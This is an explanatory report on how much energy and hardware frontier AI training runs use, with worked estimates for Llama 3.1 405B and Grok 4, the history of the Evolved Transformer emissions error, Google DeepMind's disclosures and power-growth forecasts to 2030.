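# The energy and hardware efficiency of training frontier AI, and how Google DeepMind has reduced compute needs

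## What determines the energy a training run uses

Training turns a program full of arbitrary numbers into a working AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot. This consists almost entirely of arithmetic, which uses electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier models, the most capable or most compute-intensive of their time, at around 10^26 operations each. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, one training run would take about 400 million years. AI companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once.

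The electricity a training run uses depends on the size of the model, the amount of text it is trained on, the chips, how much of the chips' time is wasted, and the data centre that houses them. Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that develops the Gemini models, is a good case for studying these factors together because Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models.

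### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called *parameters*, and a large model has tens of billions of them or more. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pre-training*, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in a huge body of text. The forward pass calculates these probabilities. The training software then measures the error, and the backward pass calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it. A training step is one forward and one backward pass on a batch of perhaps four million tokens.

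*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model generates several attempts at a problem, for instance in mathematics or programming, a checker scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning each update makes the earlier attempts outdated, so the model has to generate new ones. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this repeated generation as a bottleneck that pre-training does not have.

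The chips are *accelerators*, built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A run needs thousands of them, mainly to finish in a reasonable time. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, gives an example in its chapter *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*. It uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A single TPU v5p, a chip from 2023, would need 435 years for this training at its full rated speed. A pod of 8,960 TPUs, connected by a dedicated fast network, would need about 44 days at 40% of that speed. Only 225 chips would have enough memory for the run, but they would take 1,752 days.

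Chips that divide the work of a training run must exchange results, and they sit idle if the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. In the simplest arrangement, data-parallel training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and its own share of the text, and the groups average their updates at every step. If Llama 3 were trained this way on a full pod, each chip would get 468 tokens per step, but it would need roughly 850 to stay busy during the exchange. Austin and colleagues therefore also split the model's individual matrices across groups of four chips, so that the communication takes less time than the arithmetic.

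### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 is one FLOP, and adding 0.3 to the result is another. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, but many publications confusingly write "FLOPs" for both the amount and the rate. The *training compute* of a model is the total FLOP used to train it.

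Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of six. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass takes 4 more, because it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size. One computes the effect of each parameter on the error. The other computes the effect of the layer's inputs, which the software needs to repeat the procedure for the preceding layer. For the Llama 3 model above, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

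The rule leaves out part of the computation for *attention*, the operation in which a model relates each token to the others in its context. The omitted computation grows with the length of the context. Austin and colleagues estimate its ratio to the rest of the computation as T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in the context and D is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of about 8,000, the omitted part equals the rest only when the context reaches around 64,000 tokens. The error is modest at the shorter contexts typical of pre-training. For Meta's older Llama 2 models, with contexts of 4,096 tokens, a fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% above the rule's estimate for the smallest model and 20% above it for the largest.

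The formula needs adjusting in two cases. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only the active parameters are counted. In reinforcement learning, the multiplier is higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10 × parameters × tokens, counting the tokens in the problems and in all the attempts at them. The 10 is made up of 2 for generating the attempts, 2 for running a fixed reference model over them as a comparison, and 6 for updating the model. A method without the reference model would need 8.

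### From operations to electricity

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1,000 watts for a day uses 24 kilowatt-hours. A watt is one joule per second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

Manufacturers give each chip a *rated power* (also called TDP), the maximum sustained power they designed it for. A chip rated at 1,000 watts might average 700 in a real run. Comparisons between chips often divide peak speed by rated power, since both are on the data sheet. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) compare Google's chips this way in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, but acknowledge that other Google engineers recommend using performance and power measured on real workloads.

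No chip sustains its peak speed. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters around in memory. *Utilisation*, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s that does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s has a utilisation of 40%. MFU deliberately excludes arithmetic that chips repeat to save memory. Keeping every intermediate result of the forward pass until the backward pass needs it would take too much memory (84 terabytes in one example from the textbook), so engineers discard many of these results and have the chips recalculate them. The repeated arithmetic uses electricity but isn't included in the count of 6 operations per parameter and token, so it lowers utilisation.

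Published utilization values vary widely. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* lists 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 32% for DeepMind's Gopher and 46% for Google's PaLM, along with 44–56% for Google's benchmark runs, which used synthetic text and stopped well before training was complete. Outside estimates are lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pre-training at two Chinese companies, whose H800 chips have weaker memory and network connections than Nvidia's standard H100. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These values are lower because the model has to generate text token by token, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. This uncertainty affects an energy estimate far more than the missing attention term does.

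*Goodput* is the percentage of a run's time in which training makes progress. A system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90%. Jouppi and colleagues report 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several pods in more than one data centre.

The last term is *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A site that takes in 130 megawatt-hours while its computers use 100 has a PUE of 1.3, and the other 30 go mostly to cooling and losses in power equipment. "Computers" here includes the processors, memory and network gear around each accelerator. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the AI chips, so anyone estimating total energy from the chips alone has to more than double the result.

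### The energy identity

These terms fit together in a few steps. Dividing training compute by a chip's peak FLOP/s, and then by utilisation and goodput, gives the number of chip-seconds the run takes. Multiplying by the power of each chip, including its share of the surrounding machine, gives the energy of the computers. Multiplying by PUE gives the energy of the site. Since peak FLOP/s divided by watts is peak FLOP per joule, the whole calculation becomes:

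energy = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × goodput) × site overhead

average power = energy ÷ duration

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run with nearly the same formula, but they use a chip's hourly rent in place of power and include no separate term for goodput.

As an example with invented inputs, suppose a run needs 10^26 FLOP, and each accelerator has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the rest of the machine. This gives a peak of 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 40% utilisation and 90% goodput, the hardware does 3.6 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule, so the computers need 2.8 × 10^14 joules, or 77 gigawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.3 brings the total to 100 gigawatt-hours. A 100-day run would need about 32,000 accelerators and draw an average of 42 megawatts. If utilisation held up, twice as many accelerators could finish in half the time, using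 the same energy but double the power.

| Factor | In the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | A better balance of model size and data, mixture-of-experts, distillation, data selection |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 10^12 | New chip generations, arithmetic with fewer bits |
| Utilisation | 40% | Faster software for the core operations, communication that overlaps with arithmetic |
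| Goodput | 90% | Fewer failures, faster recovery, spare machines |
| Site overhead | 1.3 | Better cooling and power conversion |
| Duration | 100 days | The number of chips (alters power, leaves energy roughly alone) |

Distillation, in the top row, means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Training across several data centres, which has no row of its own, divides the power between sites and affects energy use through utilisation and goodput.

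Utilisation, goodput and overhead cannot improve beyond 1. If the invented run reached 1 on all three, its energy would fall from 100 to 28 gigawatt-hours, the lowest these three factors could bring it. Chips and algorithms have more room to improve. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak performance per rated watt rose roughly 30-fold over five generations of TPU.

The factors in the formula are not fully independent. 8-bit arithmetic on Google's Ironwood chip, described in *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs* (Yu and Berry, 2026), in theory doubles throughput over the usual 16-bit format. If memory and network cannot supply data twice as fast, utilisation falls and part of that gain is lost. Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic per token but requires chips to send tokens to one another and back, which can also leave them waiting. A waiting chip draws less power than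 a busy one, so halving utilisation does not quite double the energy. Reinforcement learning runs at much lower utilisation than pre-training, so a careful estimate calculates the two stages separately and adds the results.

The identity also covers only the final run. Companies do many experiments first and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP, but spending may be the better guide to energy, since a company pays for chips by the hour and they draw power during those hours whether or not it uses them well.

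### Whose work counts as DeepMind's

DeepMind started in 2010 (Hassabis, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023), and Google bought it in 2014 (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). Google then had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind and the Brain team within Google Research, until it merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023 under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The rest of Google Research remained a separate organisation.

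Work by DeepMind and Google before their merger is easy to credit to the wrong group. Pichai and Hassabis's merger announcement, *Google DeepMind*, lists both groups' achievements together, including the Go program AlphaGo, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and distillation. DeepMind developed AlphaGo. Google developed the Transformer and distillation, did the early mixture-of-experts work on language models, and built Pathways, software that coordinates thousands of accelerators. *Pathways* (2022) described that software a year before the merger. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had a utilisation of 32%, and Google trained PaLM, which had a utilisation of 46%.

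Since the merger, the Gemini models have been Google DeepMind's own work, but Google's hardware engineers still develop the TPU. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and Hassabis became its chair. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) lists Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, but not chips or data centres.

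## Measuring and estimating the energy of one training run

Most published figures for the energy used in a frontier training run are estimates by outsiders who had no access to electricity meter readings. In their literature review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) point out that developers have not disclosed the compute, energy or emissions of several recent frontier models. Outsiders start from what the developer has published, such as the number of hours the chips ran, and make assumptions about the rest.

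### Llama 3.1 405B from public figures

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good model to practise on because Meta published nearly all the inputs. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, about 15.6 trillion tokens and up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

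This matches the compute budget in Meta's paper. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces the model card, a data sheet that Meta released with the model. According to the card, training took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s rated at 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If all 16,384 chips ran the whole time, training took 78 days and the chips alone drew 11.5 megawatts.

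The same numbers also provide a check on utilisation. Spread over 30.84 million GPU-hours, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP comes to 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the chips averaged about 35% of their peak over all the hours Meta counted. Meta reports 38–43% utilisation during the run and says that more than 90% of the elapsed time was useful training. Multiplying 41%, near the middle of that range, by 90% gives 37%, which suggests that the published figures are roughly consistent.

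Without the chip-hours, the estimate would have been much worse. An outsider who knew only the FLOP and assumed 40% utilisation would have calculated 26.7 million chip-hours, 13% too few. Assuming 15–35% utilisation, as Denain and Wu do for pre-training at two Chinese companies, would have given anywhere from 31 to 71 million.

The 21.6 GWh figure covers only the chips. The model card describes its power figure as adjusted for data-centre overhead, yet the figure is exactly the H100's rated 700 watts. Meta's emissions estimate of 8,930 tonnes of CO2 also seems to omit other equipment. Divided by 21.6 GWh, it comes to 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is about the average for American power plants without counting any extra electricity use. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrchrisadams asked how Meta had calculated its emissions (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*).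 Meta's link for the method led to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which is about Google. Meta's paper on the earlier Llama 2 explained that Meta had used the chips' rated power and left out the network, the rest of each server and the cooling.

### What an H100 server draws

An H100 server usually holds eight H100 chips, plus ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates the whole machine at 10.2 kilowatts. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared this rating with the power such servers draw during training. They measured one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and added data that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to an industry benchmark from training runs on up to 64 servers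 at once. The nine training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to a language model the size of GPT-3.

The Brookhaven server drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 in a stress test that pushed all its processors to the limit. The training job that used the most power averaged 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the server's rating. A job that kept the chips only 36% busy still drew 4.6 kilowatts, more than half the power drawn in the stress test.

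Multiplying a job's duration by the server's rated power missed the measured energy by 37% on average, usually because it was too high. Counting only the rated power of the eight chips (5.6 kilowatts) missed by 27%, usually because it was too low. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula that starts at idle power and levels off as the work gets heavier:

server power = idle power + active power × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

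x is the number of FLOP each server performs per training step, and the active power is 6.9 kilowatts for language models. The formula's average error was about 11.4% on the jobs used to fit it and 5.4% on four other jobs. All the jobs were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that clusters of tens of thousands of chips may behave differently.

A second way to estimate a whole site's energy use from its chips is to use multipliers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, assumes that a chip draws three quarters of its rated power on average. It multiplies this by 2.03 to account for the other hardware and by a PUE of 1.2. The table shows both approaches applied to Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours.

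| What the estimate covers | Watts per chip | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, at rated power | 700 | 21.6 GWh |
| Servers, at the highest average Newkirk and colleagues measured | 975 | 30 GWh |
| Servers, at rated power | 1,275 | 39 GWh |
| Whole site: measured servers, PUE of 1.1 | 1,073 | 33 GWh |
| Whole site: Epoch AI's multipliers | 1,279 | 39 GWh |

The best estimate for the site is therefore about 33 to 39 GWh, or 1.5 to 1.8 times the figure for the chips. Meta's emissions estimate would rise in proportion, to roughly 14,000–16,000 tonnes. About half the difference between the two site estimates comes from the PUE, and the rest comes from the multiplier for other hardware, which is uncertain. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses a multiplier of 1.74, also from Epoch AI, while the estimate above uses 2.03.

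These corrections don't automatically apply to other chips. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson of Google and his colleagues, reports the measured power of the machines that trained four of Google's language models. The machines used TPU v3 chips, which were rated at 450 watts, but averaged only 245 to 310 watts per chip, even with memory, network, fans and host processors included. Unlike GPUs, these TPUs could not raise their clock speed when they had power to spare, so they ran well below their rating. A TPU v3's rated power was therefore far too high an estimate of the whole machine's power per chip, whereas an H100's is too low.

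Patterson's team also obtained measurements from OpenAI for GPT-3, whose training used 1.29 GWh and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as many FLOP but only 26 to 31 times as much energy.

### How an estimate went wrong by a factor of 88

Misunderstanding what a company ran can cause a much larger error than getting the power wrong. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the emissions from training several language models. They included a *neural architecture search*, in which software tries many model designs and keeps the best. Google had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer. Strubell's team estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime.

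The true figure was 3.2 tonnes. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, attributes the gap between this and Strubell's estimate to two assumptions. Strubell's team had no access to Google's TPUs or data centres, so they extrapolated from an older Nvidia chip in an average American data centre, which made the estimate about 5 times too high. They also assumed that the search trained every candidate at full size, thousands of times over. Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a much smaller task and scaled up only the designs the search found, so this assumption inflated the estimate by another factor of 18.7. Together, the two errors made the estimate 88 times too high. The search ran on 200 TPUs for just under a week and used 7.5 megawatt-hours.

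Many readers then also mistook the emissions from the search for those from training one model. Slashdot's *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon*, whose headline goes on to compare this with the lifetime emissions of five cars, made this mistake, as did some later research papers. According to Patterson, training the Evolved Transformer once, on the task that Strubell's team had examined, took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg of CO2, about 120,000 times less than the widely quoted emissions figure.

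A search also doesn't have to be repeated for each model. Google reused the Evolved Transformer design for its chatbot Meena, and Patterson's team calculated that this saved 48.5 tonnes of CO2, about 15 times the emissions of the search.

Patterson worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower number. But the explanation is specific, and the 2021 paper lists the chips, days and watts behind it. It also acknowledges that the use of a smaller task was hard to see from the original publication. Its first recommendation is that researchers measure and report the energy use of large projects themselves, so that others don't have to estimate it later. Strubell made suggestions for the paper and has since co-authored both of the measurement studies cited above, by Newkirk and colleagues and by Morrison and colleagues.

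### The final run, the research and the serving

The Evolved Transformer story is an example of a more general confusion about "the energy of an AI model". The phrase can mean at least three things: the energy used for the final training run, for all the research behind it, or for answering users' requests afterwards, which is called *serving* or *inference*.

Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research spending on compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion research compute budget on final runs. These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share, the highest of the three at 22.6%, would fall to about 12% without the training of one video model.

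Morrison and colleagues have better data, though for much smaller models. They measured the power of each chip several times a second while the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, developed its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The whole project used about 12.3 GWh. The final runs used 1.9 GWh (16%), experiments and failed runs used roughly 8.3 GWh, and the rest went into generating artificial training data.

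Excluding data generation, development took 82% of the chip-hours, up from about half for the institute's previous models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own experiments. Development made up 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training but more than 91% in every later stage.

The Olmo measurements also show why the energy used by reinforcement learning is hard to estimate from chip-hours. The 32-billion-parameter model comes in a reasoning version, which writes out long chains of thought, and an ordinary version. The training specific to the reasoning version used 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as for the ordinary one, and 87% of that went into generating attempts at problems. The chips that generated the attempts drew about 600 watts each. The chips that updated the model spent three quarters of their time waiting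 for those attempts and drew only 130 to 220 watts each. An outsider who assumed every chip drew 700 watts would be close for the first group but several times too high for the second.

Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day would use as much energy in 55 days as the lower site estimate for Llama's training. At OpenAI, serving users and research each took about half of the computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

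Patterson reported in 2022 that machine learning had made up 10–15% of Google's energy use in each of the previous three years, with three fifths of that going to serving and two fifths to training. Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019, so training would have taken roughly 500 to 700 GWh that year. The final runs of the four language models that Patterson's team measured, from 2019 and 2020, used 0.5 GWh in total. Even allowing for all the other models Google trained, individual final runs were a tiny part of the training total at the time.

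Developers sometimes combine these quantities themselves. The French company Mistral's environmental assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, lists 20,400 tonnes of CO2 under training, but that figure also includes 18 months of use. It can't be compared with Meta's 8,930 tonnes, which cover only training and only the chips.

### A more recent estimate: Grok 4

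For the largest runs, even the chip-hours are usually a guess. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch started from 246 million H100-hours and applied the same multipliers as in the last row of the table, so its result is eight times the estimate for Llama in that row. 310 GWh is about as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, counting fuel for cars and heating as well as electricity.

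Judging by the Llama example, the multipliers might be off by about a fifth. The 246 million hours could be much further off. Epoch AI derived them from what was known about the training of Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and says that xAI's public statements are often vague.

Estimates of the emissions differ by about a factor of two. Epoch AI arrives at 154,000 tonnes of CO2 by assuming that gas supplied all the electricity, since xAI's data centre in Memphis relied mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time. A 2026 Stanford report, quoted in AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*, gives 72,816 tonnes. The difference is too large to come from assumptions about fuel alone, so the two estimates are probably based on different amounts of energy as well.

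### What Google discloses

In 2021 Google published unusually detailed figures on training. The paper by Patterson's team gives the energy used to train four of Google's language models: 86 megawatt-hours for T5, 232 for Meena, 24 for GShard and 179 for Switch Transformer. Readers can check each figure because the paper also lists the number of chips, the days they ran, their average power and the data centre's PUE. For Meena, 1,024 chips averaging 289 watts each for 30 days, with a PUE of 1.09, comes to 232 megawatt-hours.

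Google appears to have published no such figure for any Gemini model, including Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. For Gemini 2.5, it has disclosed the chip (the TPU v5p) and the goodput, but not how many pods it used or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate the chip-hours. They also can't calculate FLOP from parameters and tokens, because Google keeps both numbers secret. Google did report pre-training emissions in 2024 for Gemma, its family of smaller models that anyone can download, but as Morrison and colleagues note, it did not break the total down by model or stage.

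Google's detailed published energy figures are for serving models. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. Accelerators account for 58% of this, and the rest goes to their host processors and memory, idle reserve machines, and cooling and power losses. Many earlier estimates were narrower and counted only the active chips.

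The study leaves out training, which is one reason its figure is lower than Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours. It also covers only text requests, not images or video. Because the figure is a median, a minority of very long requests can use a lot of energy without affecting it. Google gives neither the average nor the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate total energy use from the median. Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of data centres at the University of California, Riverside, criticised the accompanying water estimate for leaving out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity.

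## How much power frontier training draws, and what limits its growth

The power a training run draws determines where it can take place, because a data centre has to supply electricity to tens of thousands of chips or more at once, continuously for months. The run's electricity bill and emissions depend on the total energy it uses over that time.

### One run and the site that hosts it

Epoch AI estimates the power needed to train individual models, counting servers, cooling and other equipment as well as the chips. These are some of its figures:

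| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.8 MW |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 MW |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110 MW |

Most of the growth in power draw came from using more chips, since the power each chip draws rose by only a few percent a year. Training Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more than twice as many operations as training GPT-4 but drew slightly less power, which suggests more efficient chips, a longer run or both.

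xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, at a site called Colossus. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, the site had a peak capacity of around 150 MW and took about 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Grok 4 may have drawn more. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours and 310 GWh would mean 102 days at 126 MW on 100,000 chips, or 51 days at 252 MW on 200,000. EPRI could not establish how many chips were running at the time.

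The largest sites can now draw several times as much power as any of these runs did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site, has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

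These site figures are capacities, meaning the power the computers could draw if all of them ran at full load. They exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20% for the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, and 40% for others. With those defaults, Colossus 2 would need more total power than New Carlisle, roughly 1,320 MW compared with 1,240 MW. The ranking is uncertain, though, because an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site can also run many jobs at once, including experiments and serving models to users, so a gigawatt site does not imply a gigawatt training run.

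A site's capacity in watts also differs from its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest site in November 2026 because that ranking uses computing capacity, and Colossus 2's chips do more computation per watt than New Carlisle's.

The record for computing capacity at one site has grown faster than the record for power. Epoch AI found that the computing record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, starting from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips at a Google site in Nebraska. The power record has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Each year, computing capacity has therefore grown about 3.3 times and power about 2.3 times. This means computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4 times a year, which is close to the rate at which the leading chips have improved.

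### How much of a site's power reaches the chips

GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre at peak load. Epoch AI calculated this from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems, working outwards from the chip in three steps. The processors, internal connections and other parts of the server multiply the chips' power by 1.53. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply it by another 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a further factor of 1.4:

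1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The chips' share is 1 ÷ 2.44, or 41%. The rest of the servers take about 22%, the other computer equipment 9%, and cooling and losses 29%.

The first two factors multiply to 1.74, the allowance for other hardware in the Olmo 3 estimate. Epoch AI's multipliers for Grok 4 are 2.03 for other hardware and 1.2 for the building. They also multiply to 2.44, so only the split between computers and building differs.

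Real sites vary, partly because water-cooled and air-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. The 40% applies to Nvidia's hardware at full load, whereas Google's TPU sites have different servers and lower overheads.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

The power of a run is its compute divided by the computation per joule and by the duration. The growth rates combine in the same way:

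growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Training compute for frontier models has grown by 4 to 5 times a year since 2018. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improved by 40% a year (26% for a broader set of chips) and that training runs became 26–50% longer each year. EPRI's central figure for compute growth is 4.2, which gives:

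4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.4

4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5) = 2.0

Epoch AI observed that the power of training clusters grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, which lies between the two. This is a useful check because it comes from hardware records and does not depend on the other three rates.

The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 3 follows the same pattern. In just under two years, compute rose 17-fold but power only about 6-fold. Better hardware and longer training account for the remaining factor of 2.9. That is about 1.7 a year, close to the 1.76 you get by multiplying 1.4 and 1.26.

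Without efficiency gains, power would have grown about threefold each year. Hardware that improves by 40% a year becomes about ten times as efficient in seven years, so a run like Grok 3 would have drawn more than a gigawatt on hardware only as efficient as in 2018. Longer training runs also limited the growth in power, but they didn't reduce the total energy used.

### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI used the same formula to forecast the power draw of the largest training run. They expected it to reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Small differences in the assumptions change the forecast greatly, since a run drawing 120 MW in mid-2025 would reach about 4 GW at the start of 2030 at the lower rate and 14 GW at the higher one.

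The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at its historical rate and that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, partly through arithmetic with fewer bits. EPRI and Epoch AI depart from past trends mainly by assuming that training runs lengthen by only 10–20% a year. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and if they became 50% longer every year, a 100-day run would take about two years by 2030 and its model would be out of date on release. Slower growth in duration means that more of the growth in compute has to come from larger clusters.

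If developers can't make runs longer, they might accept slower growth in compute instead of building clusters faster. Epoch AI acknowledges this, so the forecast includes a simple continuation of the 2.2-fold trend, which gives the lower end of the range.

Cost could also slow the growth, since a single training cluster might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. More efficient training methods probably would not slow it by themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 by training models with around a tenth of the compute of similar American ones, but EPRI points out that compute has grown alongside such improvements for years and finds little evidence that the benefits of more compute are levelling off. The forecast does not model whether anyone can supply the power. Epoch AI concluded in an earlier analysis that compute could grow fourfold a year through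 2030, with the largest run requiring over 5 GW.

Site construction has so far kept up with the power demand of training runs. At the forecast's growth rates, the largest run in November 2026 would draw roughly 350–500 MW, which each of the three largest sites could supply. The forecast is harder to check than site capacity because developers rarely disclose how much of a site they devote to one run.

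The projects under construction fall short of the trend. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2.263 GW of computer power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then. Other sites may still fill the gap, because Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started. Fairwater would have enough power for the 1–2 GW run forecast for 2028, but no site on the list could host even the smallest run forecast for 2030 by itself.

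One of the paper's starting points, a total capacity of 5 GW for AI data centres in the United States in August 2025, already looks too low. Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW worldwide for the last quarter of that year. If half of that was in the United States, as the paper assumed for its projections, the US figure was closer to 15 GW.

### Whether power is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would let developers do more, while having more of anything else would not. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from a Washington think tank, describes power in this way and concludes that national advantage depends increasingly on turning electricity into useful AI output. The argument needs four premises:

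1. Better models require more computation.
2. Computation grows faster than efficiency, so the demand for power rises.
3. Utilities and their suppliers cannot expand as fast as AI companies want to.
4. AI companies have no sufficiently fast way around the utilities.

The growth rates above support the claim that demand for power is rising, and results from the past several years support the link between compute and better models. People disagree mainly about the supply of power.

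Amin Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, discussed power shortages on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*. According to 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, a Chinese report on the interview, he called power Google's most fundamental constraint and the one that will limit it in the long term, whereas Google knows roughly how to solve its other problems over time. He gave the example of a year in which Google wants 1 GW and the utility can deliver only 700 MW. Google might then build solar panels and batteries on the site to cover the difference, and feed their output back to the grid in the hottest months.

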